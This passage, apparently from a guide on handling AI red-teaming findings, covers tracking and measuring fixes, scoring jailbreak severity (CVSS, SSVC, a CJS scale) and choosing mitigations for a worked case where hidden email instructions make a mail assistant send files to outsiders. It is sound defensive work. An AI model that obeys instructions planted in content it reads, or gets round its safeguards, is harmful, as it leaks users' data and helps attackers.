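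One person should own each finding, because members of a team that shares one can easily leave it to somebody else. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for planning an exercise, including who will carry out the mitigation, how anyone will evaluate it and what will hold those people to account. The person who tests the fix should not be the owner, who has an interest in closing the finding. Someone other than the owner should also approve any deadline extension.

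An owner who works for a deployer often cannot fix the model. Gunter Ollman, chief technology officer of Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems), considers this the main reason for low fix rates in AI. The deployer's record should therefore give separate dates for reporting the problem to the developer and for limiting the assistant's permissions, so that the deployer does not delay its own work while waiting for the developer.

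### Storing dangerous evidence

Evidence of a vulnerability can itself be dangerous, because anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it, and its output may include instructions for a weapon. *FLARE-AI* warns that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The ordinary tracker should therefore hold only a summary. The prompts and outputs belong in an encrypted store that logs each visit and that only a few named people can open. An expert's statement that an answer was accurate and harmful can often replace the answer. Majumdar and colleagues note that working with harmful content can cause red-teamers psychological harm, so limiting access also protects staff.

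A company must not keep some kinds of evidence. Possessing sexual images of children, real or generated, or submitting them with a report can be a crime, even for someone documenting a safety failure. The *FLARE-AI* form asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Testers of an image model need legal instructions before they begin, because such an image may already be on their computers by the time they see it.

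The mail assistant's test mailboxes should contain invented files so that the logs do not expose anyone's real documents. The stored emails still contain working prompt injections, so if the company uses an AI system to summarise its tracker or sort new reports, that system could read the emails and follow the hidden instructions.

### An unpublished US report

A well-documented finding may still not reach everyone who could use it. In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner ran a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier contest that enrolled 457 people. The testers attacked systems from four owners and assessed a guide to generative AI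 risks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing reporting by WIRED, says the testers found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when the testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of the guide's categories also proved too vague to use.

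The team wrote a report that was never published. According to The Decoder, several unnamed people familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirms that the report was never published but only hints at why.

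Company representatives attended the exercise, so the owners of the four systems could have learned of the failures directly. Other companies that had built products on Llama did not have that chance, and neither did most users of NIST's guide. The organisers of a joint exercise can reduce the risk that affected people never hear of a failure by agreeing beforehand to send each confirmed finding to the system's owner immediately, and by deciding who else will receive it if the final report is delayed or cancelled.

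Publicizing findings does not guarantee follow-up either. In January 2025, CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* reported on a US Defense Department exercise in which more than 200 people tested language models for military medical services. The department expected the results to shape its policies and provide test data for evaluating future vendors. Those uses would be helpful, but they would not show that anyone had fixed the 800 vulnerabilities.

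### Whether red-teaming is for show

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every AI risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They examined six red-teaming exercises on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. The developers often gave few details of their mitigations, so outsiders struggled to tell whether the problems had been fixed. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product, and that an external team willing to recommend it usually lacks the power to enforce it.

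DEF CON's organisers were more critical after the OLMo exercise. DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the conference and the University of Chicago, headed its discussion "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit" and wrote that many great hacks had not made systems secure. It wants developers to define what a system should and should not do before anyone attacks it, and to set up lasting disclosure programmes.

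The lack of a blocked release in the six cases is, alone, weak evidence that red-teaming was only for show, because releasing a model after red-teaming is reasonable if the fixes work. Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents and accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. They also found that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Findings have since had larger consequences, as with the bypass that preceded the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

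Still, a few prominent cases cannot show what happens to ordinary findings. The charge is fair against a company that cannot say how many of its findings led to a change, or how many of those changes passed a retest. A company can get both numbers from a well-kept tracker.

### Measuring the process

The most useful measures are the share of findings fixed at each severity level, the age of open findings, the time taken to fix findings, and the share of fixed findings that recur. A finding should count as fixed only after a retest. Findings that the company closed by accepting the risk should be counted separately, because otherwise a team could improve its fix rate by accepting more risks.

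Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt, analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Customers resolved 38% of high-risk findings from tests of AI and language-model applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) puts the rate at 38.4%, compared with 77.3% for APIs, which programs use to exchange data. The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026.

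Cobalt's figures seem to support buying the kind of testing it sells, and its sample includes only organisations that bought its tests, which may be more careful than average. The AI findings also include weaknesses in the surrounding software, such as code that uses a model's output without enough checks. The figures are therefore better evidence about companies that add language models to their products than about the developers of those models. Cobalt's summary also exaggerates slightly when it says that two high-risk AI findings remain open for each one fixed, since a fix rate of 38.4% leaves about 1.6 open for each one fixed.

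Cobalt argues that the longer median is a sign of progress because teams fixed the easy problems in 2025 and moved on to harder ones in 2026. This is plausible, but the median can rise even if all findings are equally hard. Suppose a company confirms 100 findings on the same day. Ninety days later it has closed 38, all within the first 60 days and at a median of 20 days, and 62 remain open. Only about 20 of the 100 findings were closed by day 20, but a manager who hears that "the median time to fix is 20 days" may think that half of them were.

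The 20-day figure leaves out every finding that is still open. The median for all 100 is the time by which the company has closed 50, and it has 12 to go. On day 90 nobody can know what that median will be, only that it will exceed 90 days. Now suppose that the team works through its backlog and closes 40 of the old findings on day 120:

| | Day 90 | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 38 | 78 |
| Still open | 62 | 22 |
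| Median time to fix, closed findings only | 20 days | 120 days |
| Time taken to close half of all 100 | unknown, over 90 days | 120 days |

The usual median rose from 20 to 120 days because the team cleared its backlog, as it should have. If it had ignored the backlog, the median would have stayed at 20 days. A company that rewards a low median therefore gives its staff a reason to leave old findings open. Cobalt's fix rate and median both rose between 2025 and 2026. Clearing a backlog would raise both, but this effect cannot be separated from that of harder or slower work using the published totals.

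Findings usually arrive at different times, and some of the open ones may be too new to count against the team. Suppose that 30 of the 62 open findings are only ten days old and the other 32 are 90 days old, and that the team closed ten findings within ten days of confirming them and 28 between days 11 and 60. Of the original 100, 90% were still open at ten days. The 30 new findings provide no information beyond that age, which leaves 60 to follow, of which 32 were still open at 60 days. The estimated share open after 60 days is

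0.90 × 32/60 = 48%.

The team would therefore close half the findings in a little under 60 days, assuming it handles new ones the way it handled the old ones. Medical researchers use the same method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to estimate survival times when some patients are still alive.

Cyentia Institute recommends a similar measure, the half-life of high-risk findings, which also accounts for those still open. In its data on all kinds of systems, the best teams resolved half their high-risk findings in 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249. Customers had resolved fewer than half of Cobalt's AI findings, so its 36-day median for AI is not a half-life.

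The age of open findings is simpler to report and harder to misread. On day 90 of the first example, a manager would learn that 62 findings had been open for 90 days. The report should also list the oldest finding at each severity and the number past their original deadlines, including any that have since received an extension.

Tracking recurrence shows whether fixes lasted. If the attacks behind five of the 38 closed findings start working again, the company has fixed only 33. It should reopen those five under their old identifiers, because new ones would make old problems look recent. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 and then on its successor would count as a recurrence if DeepSeek had ever recorded it as fixed.

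Managers need to see these measures together because they may be much more optimistic than the people doing the work. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners. Among top executives, 57% believed their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing findings, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. Many organisations aimed to fix high-risk findings within seven days, but the median organisation took 39 days.

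## Ranking findings by severity

A company with more confirmed findings than its engineers can fix at once has to decide which to fix first. The company must rank the mail assistant's file leak, MA-014 in its tracker, by 6 November, and the ranking will set the date for a fix.

### What a ranking has to weigh

Suppose the testers also found a prompt that makes the assistant rude to its user 90% of the time. A list sorted by attack success rate would put this prompt far above the hidden instruction that leaks files, which works 3% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts each, the prompt would produce about 900 rude replies and the hidden instruction about 30 leaked files. The leaks would still be the bigger problem if each one did more than 30 times as much harm as a rude reply. A leaked contract or medical record can't be taken back, and it does far more harm than that.

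The findings also differ in who can cause the harm and who suffers it. A user has to type the rude prompt, so the person who sees the insult is usually the one who provoked it. Anyone who knows a user's address can send the hidden instruction, and the victim doesn't have to do anything, so all the assistant's users are exposed. Email is also nearly free, so an attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending fifty emails instead of one.

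A finding's rank should also depend on what an attacker could do without the system. Without the assistant, the attacker would have to trick the user into sending the file or break into the user's drive, so the assistant makes a real difference. If the drive were already public, the leak would add almost nothing. For a jailbreak, the comparison is with search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and other AI models. The capability gain, also called uplift, is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what they could do already.

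### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Software companies mostly rank vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 came out in 2023, but many organisations still use version 3.1, in which the scorer makes eight choices and a fixed formula turns them into a base score. Four choices concern the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. Another is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three are how much confidentiality, integrity and availability are lost. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are High.

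The file leak fits this system fairly well. The attack works over a network, the attacker needs no privileges, the user doesn't have to do anything, and the main loss is of confidentiality. Complexity is harder to score, because CVSS treats it as low when an attacker can expect repeatable success. One scorer might decide that a 3% success rate doesn't qualify, while another might argue that it does because anyone can send fifty emails. The leak scores 7.5 (High) with low complexity and 5.9 (Medium) with high complexity. If the assistant reads an email only when its user asks for a summary, a scorer could also decide that the attack requires user action, which would lower the 5.9 to 5.3.

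CVSS is much less suited to jailbreaks. It was built to measure damage to computer systems, and the people a jailbreak harms may never have used the system. When someone gets instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot, the chatbot's own data stays secret, intact and available. The CVSS formula gives a base score of 0 when none of those three is lost, so the jailbreak gets the same score as the rude prompt.

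Base scores have also proved a poor guide to what to fix first in ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article from a cybersecurity newsletter, notes that the scores omit whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed, and what the business uses it for. The article cites research that found fixing vulnerabilities by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. Many security teams therefore add the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would be hard to build because the estimate depends on a shared catalogue of flaws and records of real attacks, which most jailbreaks lack.

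### Scores, classes and decision trees for AI

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Like CVSS, it has a numerical score and an online calculator, but it covers problems specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. It focuses first on the risks of AI agents, so it should suit the mail assistant. The system had reached version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it in mid-2026. A company that uses a draft should record the version beside each score, because the same finding may score differently under the next version.

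Microsoft sorts AI vulnerabilities into severity classes instead of calculating a numeric score. For prompt injection, its published classification gives the most weight to who is affected. A manipulated answer ranks low if only the attacker sees it and much higher if it harms other users. The file leak would rank near the top because a stranger obtains another person's data, while the rude prompt would rank near the bottom.

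A decision tree gives an action instead of a score. The best-known one for vulnerabilities is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). According to Resilient Cyber, BOD 26-04, a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has replaced CVSS with SSVC for setting federal agencies' repair deadlines. In the tree that CISA published in 2022, an analyst determines whether anyone is known to be exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether it gives partial or total control, and how much the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer watching. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and telling supervisors, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible with senior leaders involved.

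For the file leak, an attacker could automate the emails and would gain only partial control. The remaining two answers depend on who is using the assistant and what attackers have done so far:

| Where the assistant is in use | No known attacks | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business, moderate dependence | Track | Attend |
| Hospital, high dependence | Attend | Act |

An ordinary business would thus leave the leak for its normal schedule, although Microsoft's classes would put it near the top. The tree would also give the rude prompt "Track", so it would not help the business choose between the two. The tree ranks the leak lower than Microsoft does because it relies heavily on evidence of real attacks. That makes sense for software, where there are far too many published flaws to fix at once and attackers use only a small share of them. It makes less sense for the mail assistant,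 because prompt injections are rare in its traffic and a user whose file has gone to a stranger may never find out. Before answering "no known attacks", the company should search its logs for files sent to new addresses, since without that search the answer would mean only that nobody had looked.

The decision tree better shows that the same flaw can be urgent for one customer and routine for another, a difference that is lost in a single number. A developer could rank its own repairs by severity class and give deployers the facts they need to work through a tree themselves.

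On this evidence the company should rate MA-014 High and can rate the rude prompt Low. An outsider needs only an email address to exploit MA-014, every user is exposed, and nobody can undo a leak. If company policy allows 30 days for a High finding, the fix is due by 6 December. The tracker entry should include the rating, these reasons, and what would change the rating, such as evidence of a real attack.

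### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which is designed to grade a jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do. None of the systems above was designed for this. The draft came out shortly after a reported bypass had led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wants developers and governments to be able to discuss jailbreak risk in the same terms. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Anthropic's partners in the work.

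The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step were fivefold, for instance, one CJS-4 finding would be as serious as 25 CJS-2 findings. Reporting the average level of open jailbreaks would therefore badly understate the worst of them.

Scorers grade a jailbreak on four axes. The first two in the table describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, and the other two describe how soon it could become a real problem.

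| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | Output at expert level, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
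| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack. Ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs once they have the recipe. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter many attempts but yields a professional-quality exploit is high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output reduces capability gain. If a model lists 100 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to tell which ones are real.

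The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a harmless trick could accumulate points for being public, easy and widely applicable. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0, while a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

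If capability gain is above zero, the scorer adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. The scorer can raise this level if they think the total understates the danger, but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three grounds for raising it and allows others. One is that a particular output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse. This ground matters most for a jailbreak with no capability gain of its own. Scoring stops when the gain is zero, so a company that uses the scale should make sure it doesn't overlook such combinations.

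The remaining reason to raise a finding's severity level is that no mitigation is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to patch. Difficulty of repair matters to severity because a vulnerability that stays open for a year gives attackers far more time than one that closes in a week, so it can do more total harm. But many AI vulnerabilities have no complete fix, and raising the level of all of them would leave their order unchanged. A company should therefore raise the level for this reason only when even a partial measure, such as a new filter or a limit on access, would not help.

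Three of Anthropic's hypothetical examples concern Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging tool. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021. In two of the examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and the jailbreak rates as severe. In the third, a jailbroken model does much the same thing today, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates only CJS-0.

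A finding's CJS level can also rise while the model stays the same. If a researcher reports a jailbreak in confidence and somebody later posts it online, its discoverability goes from lowest to highest. Teams should therefore date each CJS level and rescore the finding when the technique leaks or a comparable tool appears.

In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four CJS axes.

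### When rival models improve

The Fable 5 bypass shows how much a severity score depends on the baseline. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the bypass's demonstrations of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The bypass would probably score low under Anthropic's draft, even though it led to the product being taken off the market.

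Rating a jailbreak by what it adds beyond rival models can hide a problem they all share. Suppose five developers each sell a model that can be jailbroken to do the same harmful task. Each jailbreak adds nothing compared with the other four, so all five developers can record theirs as Informational. Yet if all five fixed their models, attackers would lose the ability altogether. The problem is worse if scorers count what a rival's model can do only after it has been jailbroken too, because the developer with the weakest safeguards would then set the baseline for everyone else.

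Anthropic argues that blocking a capability attackers can easily get elsewhere does little to stop them and takes a useful tool away from defenders. If many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is better for Fable to find it too, so that someone can fix it. This argument is persuasive for finding vulnerabilities, because defenders need the same output, but much less so for writing ransomware. Anthropic itself wants Fable 5's classifiers to block ransomware writing because it considers such work far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

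The industry has not agreed on which baseline to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from common practices. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice.

Until there is a common rule, a developer can score each jailbreak against two baselines, one that includes rival models used as intended and one without any AI. A large difference between the two scores would show that the risk comes from the industry as a whole, which a government would want to know even if no single developer could remove it. The developer should also count the findings it fixed separately from those that dropped to CJS-0 because the baseline changed, since otherwise its record would improve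 each time a competitor released a more dangerous model.

### When scorers disagree

People often disagree even about the severity of software vulnerabilities, which they have been rating for nearly two decades. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* and found that they judged some of its metrics inconsistently, including for very common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than they had the first time.

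CJS scorers probably face a harder task because they have to judge whether an output would significantly speed up an expert, which few people are qualified to do. Small differences also add up. If one scorer rates every axis one point higher than another does, their totals differ by four points.

The choice between zero and one point for capability gain deserves more care than any other part of the score, because scoring stops at zero. Take a jailbreak that is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks, but whose output is only slightly better than what existing tools provide. A scorer who gives it zero for capability gain rates it CJS-0, while one who gives it one point then adds high scores from the other three axes and could rate it several levels higher.

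In the scale's favour, its five broad levels require less precision than a CVSS score with a decimal place, and the published examples give scorers something to compare with. Wunder and colleagues also found that most of the CVSS users knew about its problems and still considered it useful. A company can reduce the disagreement by having two people score each jailbreak separately before they discuss it. If they still disagree about whether there is any capability gain, they can ask someone with hacking experience to try the same task with existing tools. The tracker should keep the four separate scores, because "CJS-2" alone doesn't show where the scorers disagreed.

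Automated scoring removes some of the disagreement, because the same output should get the same score every time. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, checks outputs for specific content and gives the result as a percentage. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a submission about anthrax needs at least 70% to qualify for a bounty. But this kind of checker detects whether certain technical details are present, and an answer can contain them and still be useless to someone who tries to follow it.

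### When developers grade themselves

A developer that rates its own jailbreaks has an incentive to rate them low, since a high rating can bring bad publicity, urgent work or regulatory scrutiny. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to reports from his organisation, FAR.AI, but contest their severity. Resilient Cyber objects to developers controlling the severity scale at all, and compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems, as some do.

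The rule that a level can't fall below the calculated floor gives partial protection. An executive can't lower a finding from CJS-3 to CJS-2 for business reasons. However, the developer's own staff assign the scores that determine the floor, so someone who wants a lower level can instead score the axes lower or judge the capability gain to be zero.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and considers OWASP the most natural choice because of AIVSS. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

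Who applies the scale probably matters more than who owns it. An outside scorer could take a sample of a developer's jailbreaks, including some marked CJS-0, and grade them without seeing the developer's scores. The Fable 5 case provides some precedent, since CAISI independently verified Anthropic's figure for how often its new classifier blocks the reported technique. Developers have a reason to accept such checks, because a low rating helps a company more in a dispute with a government if an outsider has confirmed it.

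### Harms outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, has no CJS level.

The four axes could be adapted to biology, but adding their scores might not work. In cybersecurity, breadth matters because a technique that works on many targets lets an attacker repeat the attack at scale. In biology, a jailbreak that unlocks only one dangerous procedure could still be catastrophic, but its low breadth score would reduce its total. Anthropic's rule that the level can be raised when a single output is severe enough would cover this case, but a scale for biology should not have to rely on an exception for its most important findings. The baseline would also need to change, from scanners and exploit tools to textbooks, published papers and the help of a trained biologist.

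0DIN's severity score, the JEF, covers several kinds of harm. It runs from 0 to 10 and rises with the number of models and vendors affected, the range of subjects on which the technique works, and the danger of the output. 0DIN began with four content tests, for methamphetamine, nerve agents, copyrighted text and political censorship. After a year of sorting real submissions, it found that attackers often use one technique for several kinds of harm. It has since expanded to seven tests, including new ones for fentanyl and anthrax.

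The JEF and the CJS scale can rank the same technique differently. A technique that works on every major vendor's model gets a higher JEF score because it affects more systems, but its capability gain on the CJS scale may be lower for each model because an attacker could get the same help from the others. The number of affected vendors is more useful for coordinating a response across the industry, while the capability gain is more useful to a single developer deciding which jailbreaks of its own models to fix first.

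Neither scale can rank the mail assistant's file leak, because the attacker learns nothing from the model and gets no help with hacking. The assistant itself sends the files, so the harm depends on its permissions. Resilient Cyber similarly notes that the same jailbreak technique poses very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in an agent with access to a company's production systems. A company that runs agents will therefore need a ranking for the actions an attacker can make its systems take, in addition to any scale it uses for the information they can reveal.

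## Choosing a mitigation

The company has until 6 December to fix MA-014, the hidden instruction that makes its mail assistant send a file to an outsider. It can choose from six main kinds of mitigation, listed here roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Mitigation | What it fixes | What it leaves | Cost to users | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account or a text pattern | The attack as reported | New accounts, reworded attacks | Small, unless harmless text fits the pattern | Developer or deployer |
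| Change the model's instructions | Some attacks, some of the time | Attacks that override the new instruction | Some harmless requests refused | Developer or deployer |
| Retrain a classifier | Many variants of an attack | Unfamiliar attacks | Harmless requests blocked | Whoever runs the classifier |
| Remove a permission or require confirmation | The harmful action, however the attacker words the attack | Harm through other permissions, careless approvals | A lost feature or an interruption | Usually the deployer |
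| Retrain the model | The weakness in every product that uses the new model | Attacks unlike the training examples | Sometimes more refusals | Developer |
| Redesign the system | Most actions that the user did not ask for | Tampered content | Less flexibility | Whoever builds the product |

The order can vary. Removing a permission takes minutes if the product already has a switch for it, and much longer if engineers have to build one.

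### Blocking and instructing

The company can block the sender of a hostile email in a minute, but the attacker can get a new address almost as quickly. Blocking works better against people who develop jailbreaks by trial and error, because their failed attempts are visible. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months of testing. Near the end, UK AISI set off many moderation flags while developing each universal jailbreak. OpenAI had switched off its account bans for these tests. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, though someone with many accounts could last longer.

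A filter for known text patterns is nearly as quick. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared five fast defences on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The researchers gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, then measured how often new attempts succeeded. Pattern filters written by a language model cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 15-fold, but did noticeably worse against altered versions.

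Another of the five defences added an instruction to each user's prompt. When the defenders had only the original examples, this worked better than both the pattern filters and a retrained classifier. It barely improved with more examples, while the classifier improved a great deal. A new instruction is therefore a reasonable stopgap for the first few hours. The mail assistant's developers could instruct it never to obey text in an email, which would make leaks less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

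### Retraining a classifier

The retrained classifier was the best of the five defences. For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the example, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues then trained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless queries. Attacks using the strategies it had seen succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% without them and about 1.3% with them.

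Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a similar process in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes the steps. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. AI agents then spend five hours writing about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and another three checking and selecting them. Many of the harmless examples closely resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to discourage gambling, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block a whole topic. Retraining takes six more hours. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs another round of training. It took 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

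The system releases the new classifier only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score counts both missed attacks and harmless requests that were blocked. Between April and June, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the AI agents wrote poor training data, and staff took it over after two failed attempts. Sangfor has kept the human confirmation at the start because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading traffic and corrupt its training.

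The latest classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on published versions of three jailbreak techniques. These tests are fixed, so they don't show how well it would do against an attacker who adapts to each update. The 16 hours start only once someone has noticed the threat.

Anthropic took longer in a more prominent case, training and announcing its classifier against the reported Fable 5 bypass within 18 days of the model's suspension. A deployer that runs its own classifier can start updating it immediately instead of waiting for the developer to release an update.

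### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that reach a threshold its operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the threshold so low that the classifiers block many requests it considers probably harmless, a group it calls the safety margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which are also part of security professionals' daily work; low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and benign uses, such as debugging. It aims to block everything prohibited or high-risk. To miss fewer of those requests, it also blocks a large share of the low-risk ones and accepts some false alarms on benign ones.

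The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer than they are may get a low-risk request past the classifier, but a request for ransomware would still be blocked. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June in this minor category, including the one Amazon found. The argument is sound as long as Anthropic has separated low-risk from high-risk requests correctly.

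Anthropic has since narrowed the margin in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block and retraining the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model. Raising the threshold alone would also have spared harmless requests, but it would have let more dangerous ones through. Retraining can improve this trade-off by making the classifier better at telling the two apart. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but did not publish the share that the classifier misses.

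The trade-off is worse for the mail assistant because hostile emails are so rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless emails. Of the million emails that arrive each day, about 10 are hostile, and the classifier stops 9 or 10 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 harmless emails, so only about one blocked email in 530 is hostile. A lower threshold might catch 99% of attacks but flag 2% of harmless mail, or 20,000 emails a day. A higher one might flag only 0.05%, or 500 emails, but miss two attacks a day.

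Most hostile emails would fail even without the classifier. If all 10 a day were attempts to leak a file and 3% worked, the assistant would leak about nine files in 30 days without the classifier and about one every two months with it. The company would block about 17,500 harmless emails for each leak it prevented.

The company could limit this disruption by doing something milder than blocking. Users could still read a flagged email themselves, but the assistant would be unable to send files during any task that involved it. The company could also pass flagged emails to a slower, more accurate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs little computing power screens every conversation and passes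 suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides what to block. The first classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without troubling users. In an early version, it passed on about 10% of traffic. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, and cost less than a fortieth as much to run as a single large classifier reading everything. Prompt injections in email are a different problem, so the mail assistant's company shouldn't assume it could match that rate.

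### Limiting what the assistant can do

Removing the assistant's ability to send files stops MA-014 immediately, whether the hidden instruction arrives in an email or a calendar invitation, but users lose a feature they may have bought the product for. A narrower measure is to ask the user to confirm before the assistant sends a file to a new address outside the organisation.

Suppose users ask the assistant to send a file to such an address 2,000 times a day, and they typed the address themselves in 1,800 of these cases. Ordinary code can compare the recipient with what the user typed, so the assistant only has to ask about the other 200. The table compares this check with the classifier, again assuming 10 hostile emails a day and a 3% success rate. The last row also assumes that the two measures fail independently.

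| Mitigation | Harmless emails blocked per day | Confirmations per day | Leaks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Classifier | 5,000 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Confirmation, if users refuse 9 in 10 leaks | 0 | 200 | 0.9 |
| Confirmation, if users refuse half | 0 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Both, if users refuse 9 in 10 leaks | 5,000 | 200 | about 0.05 |

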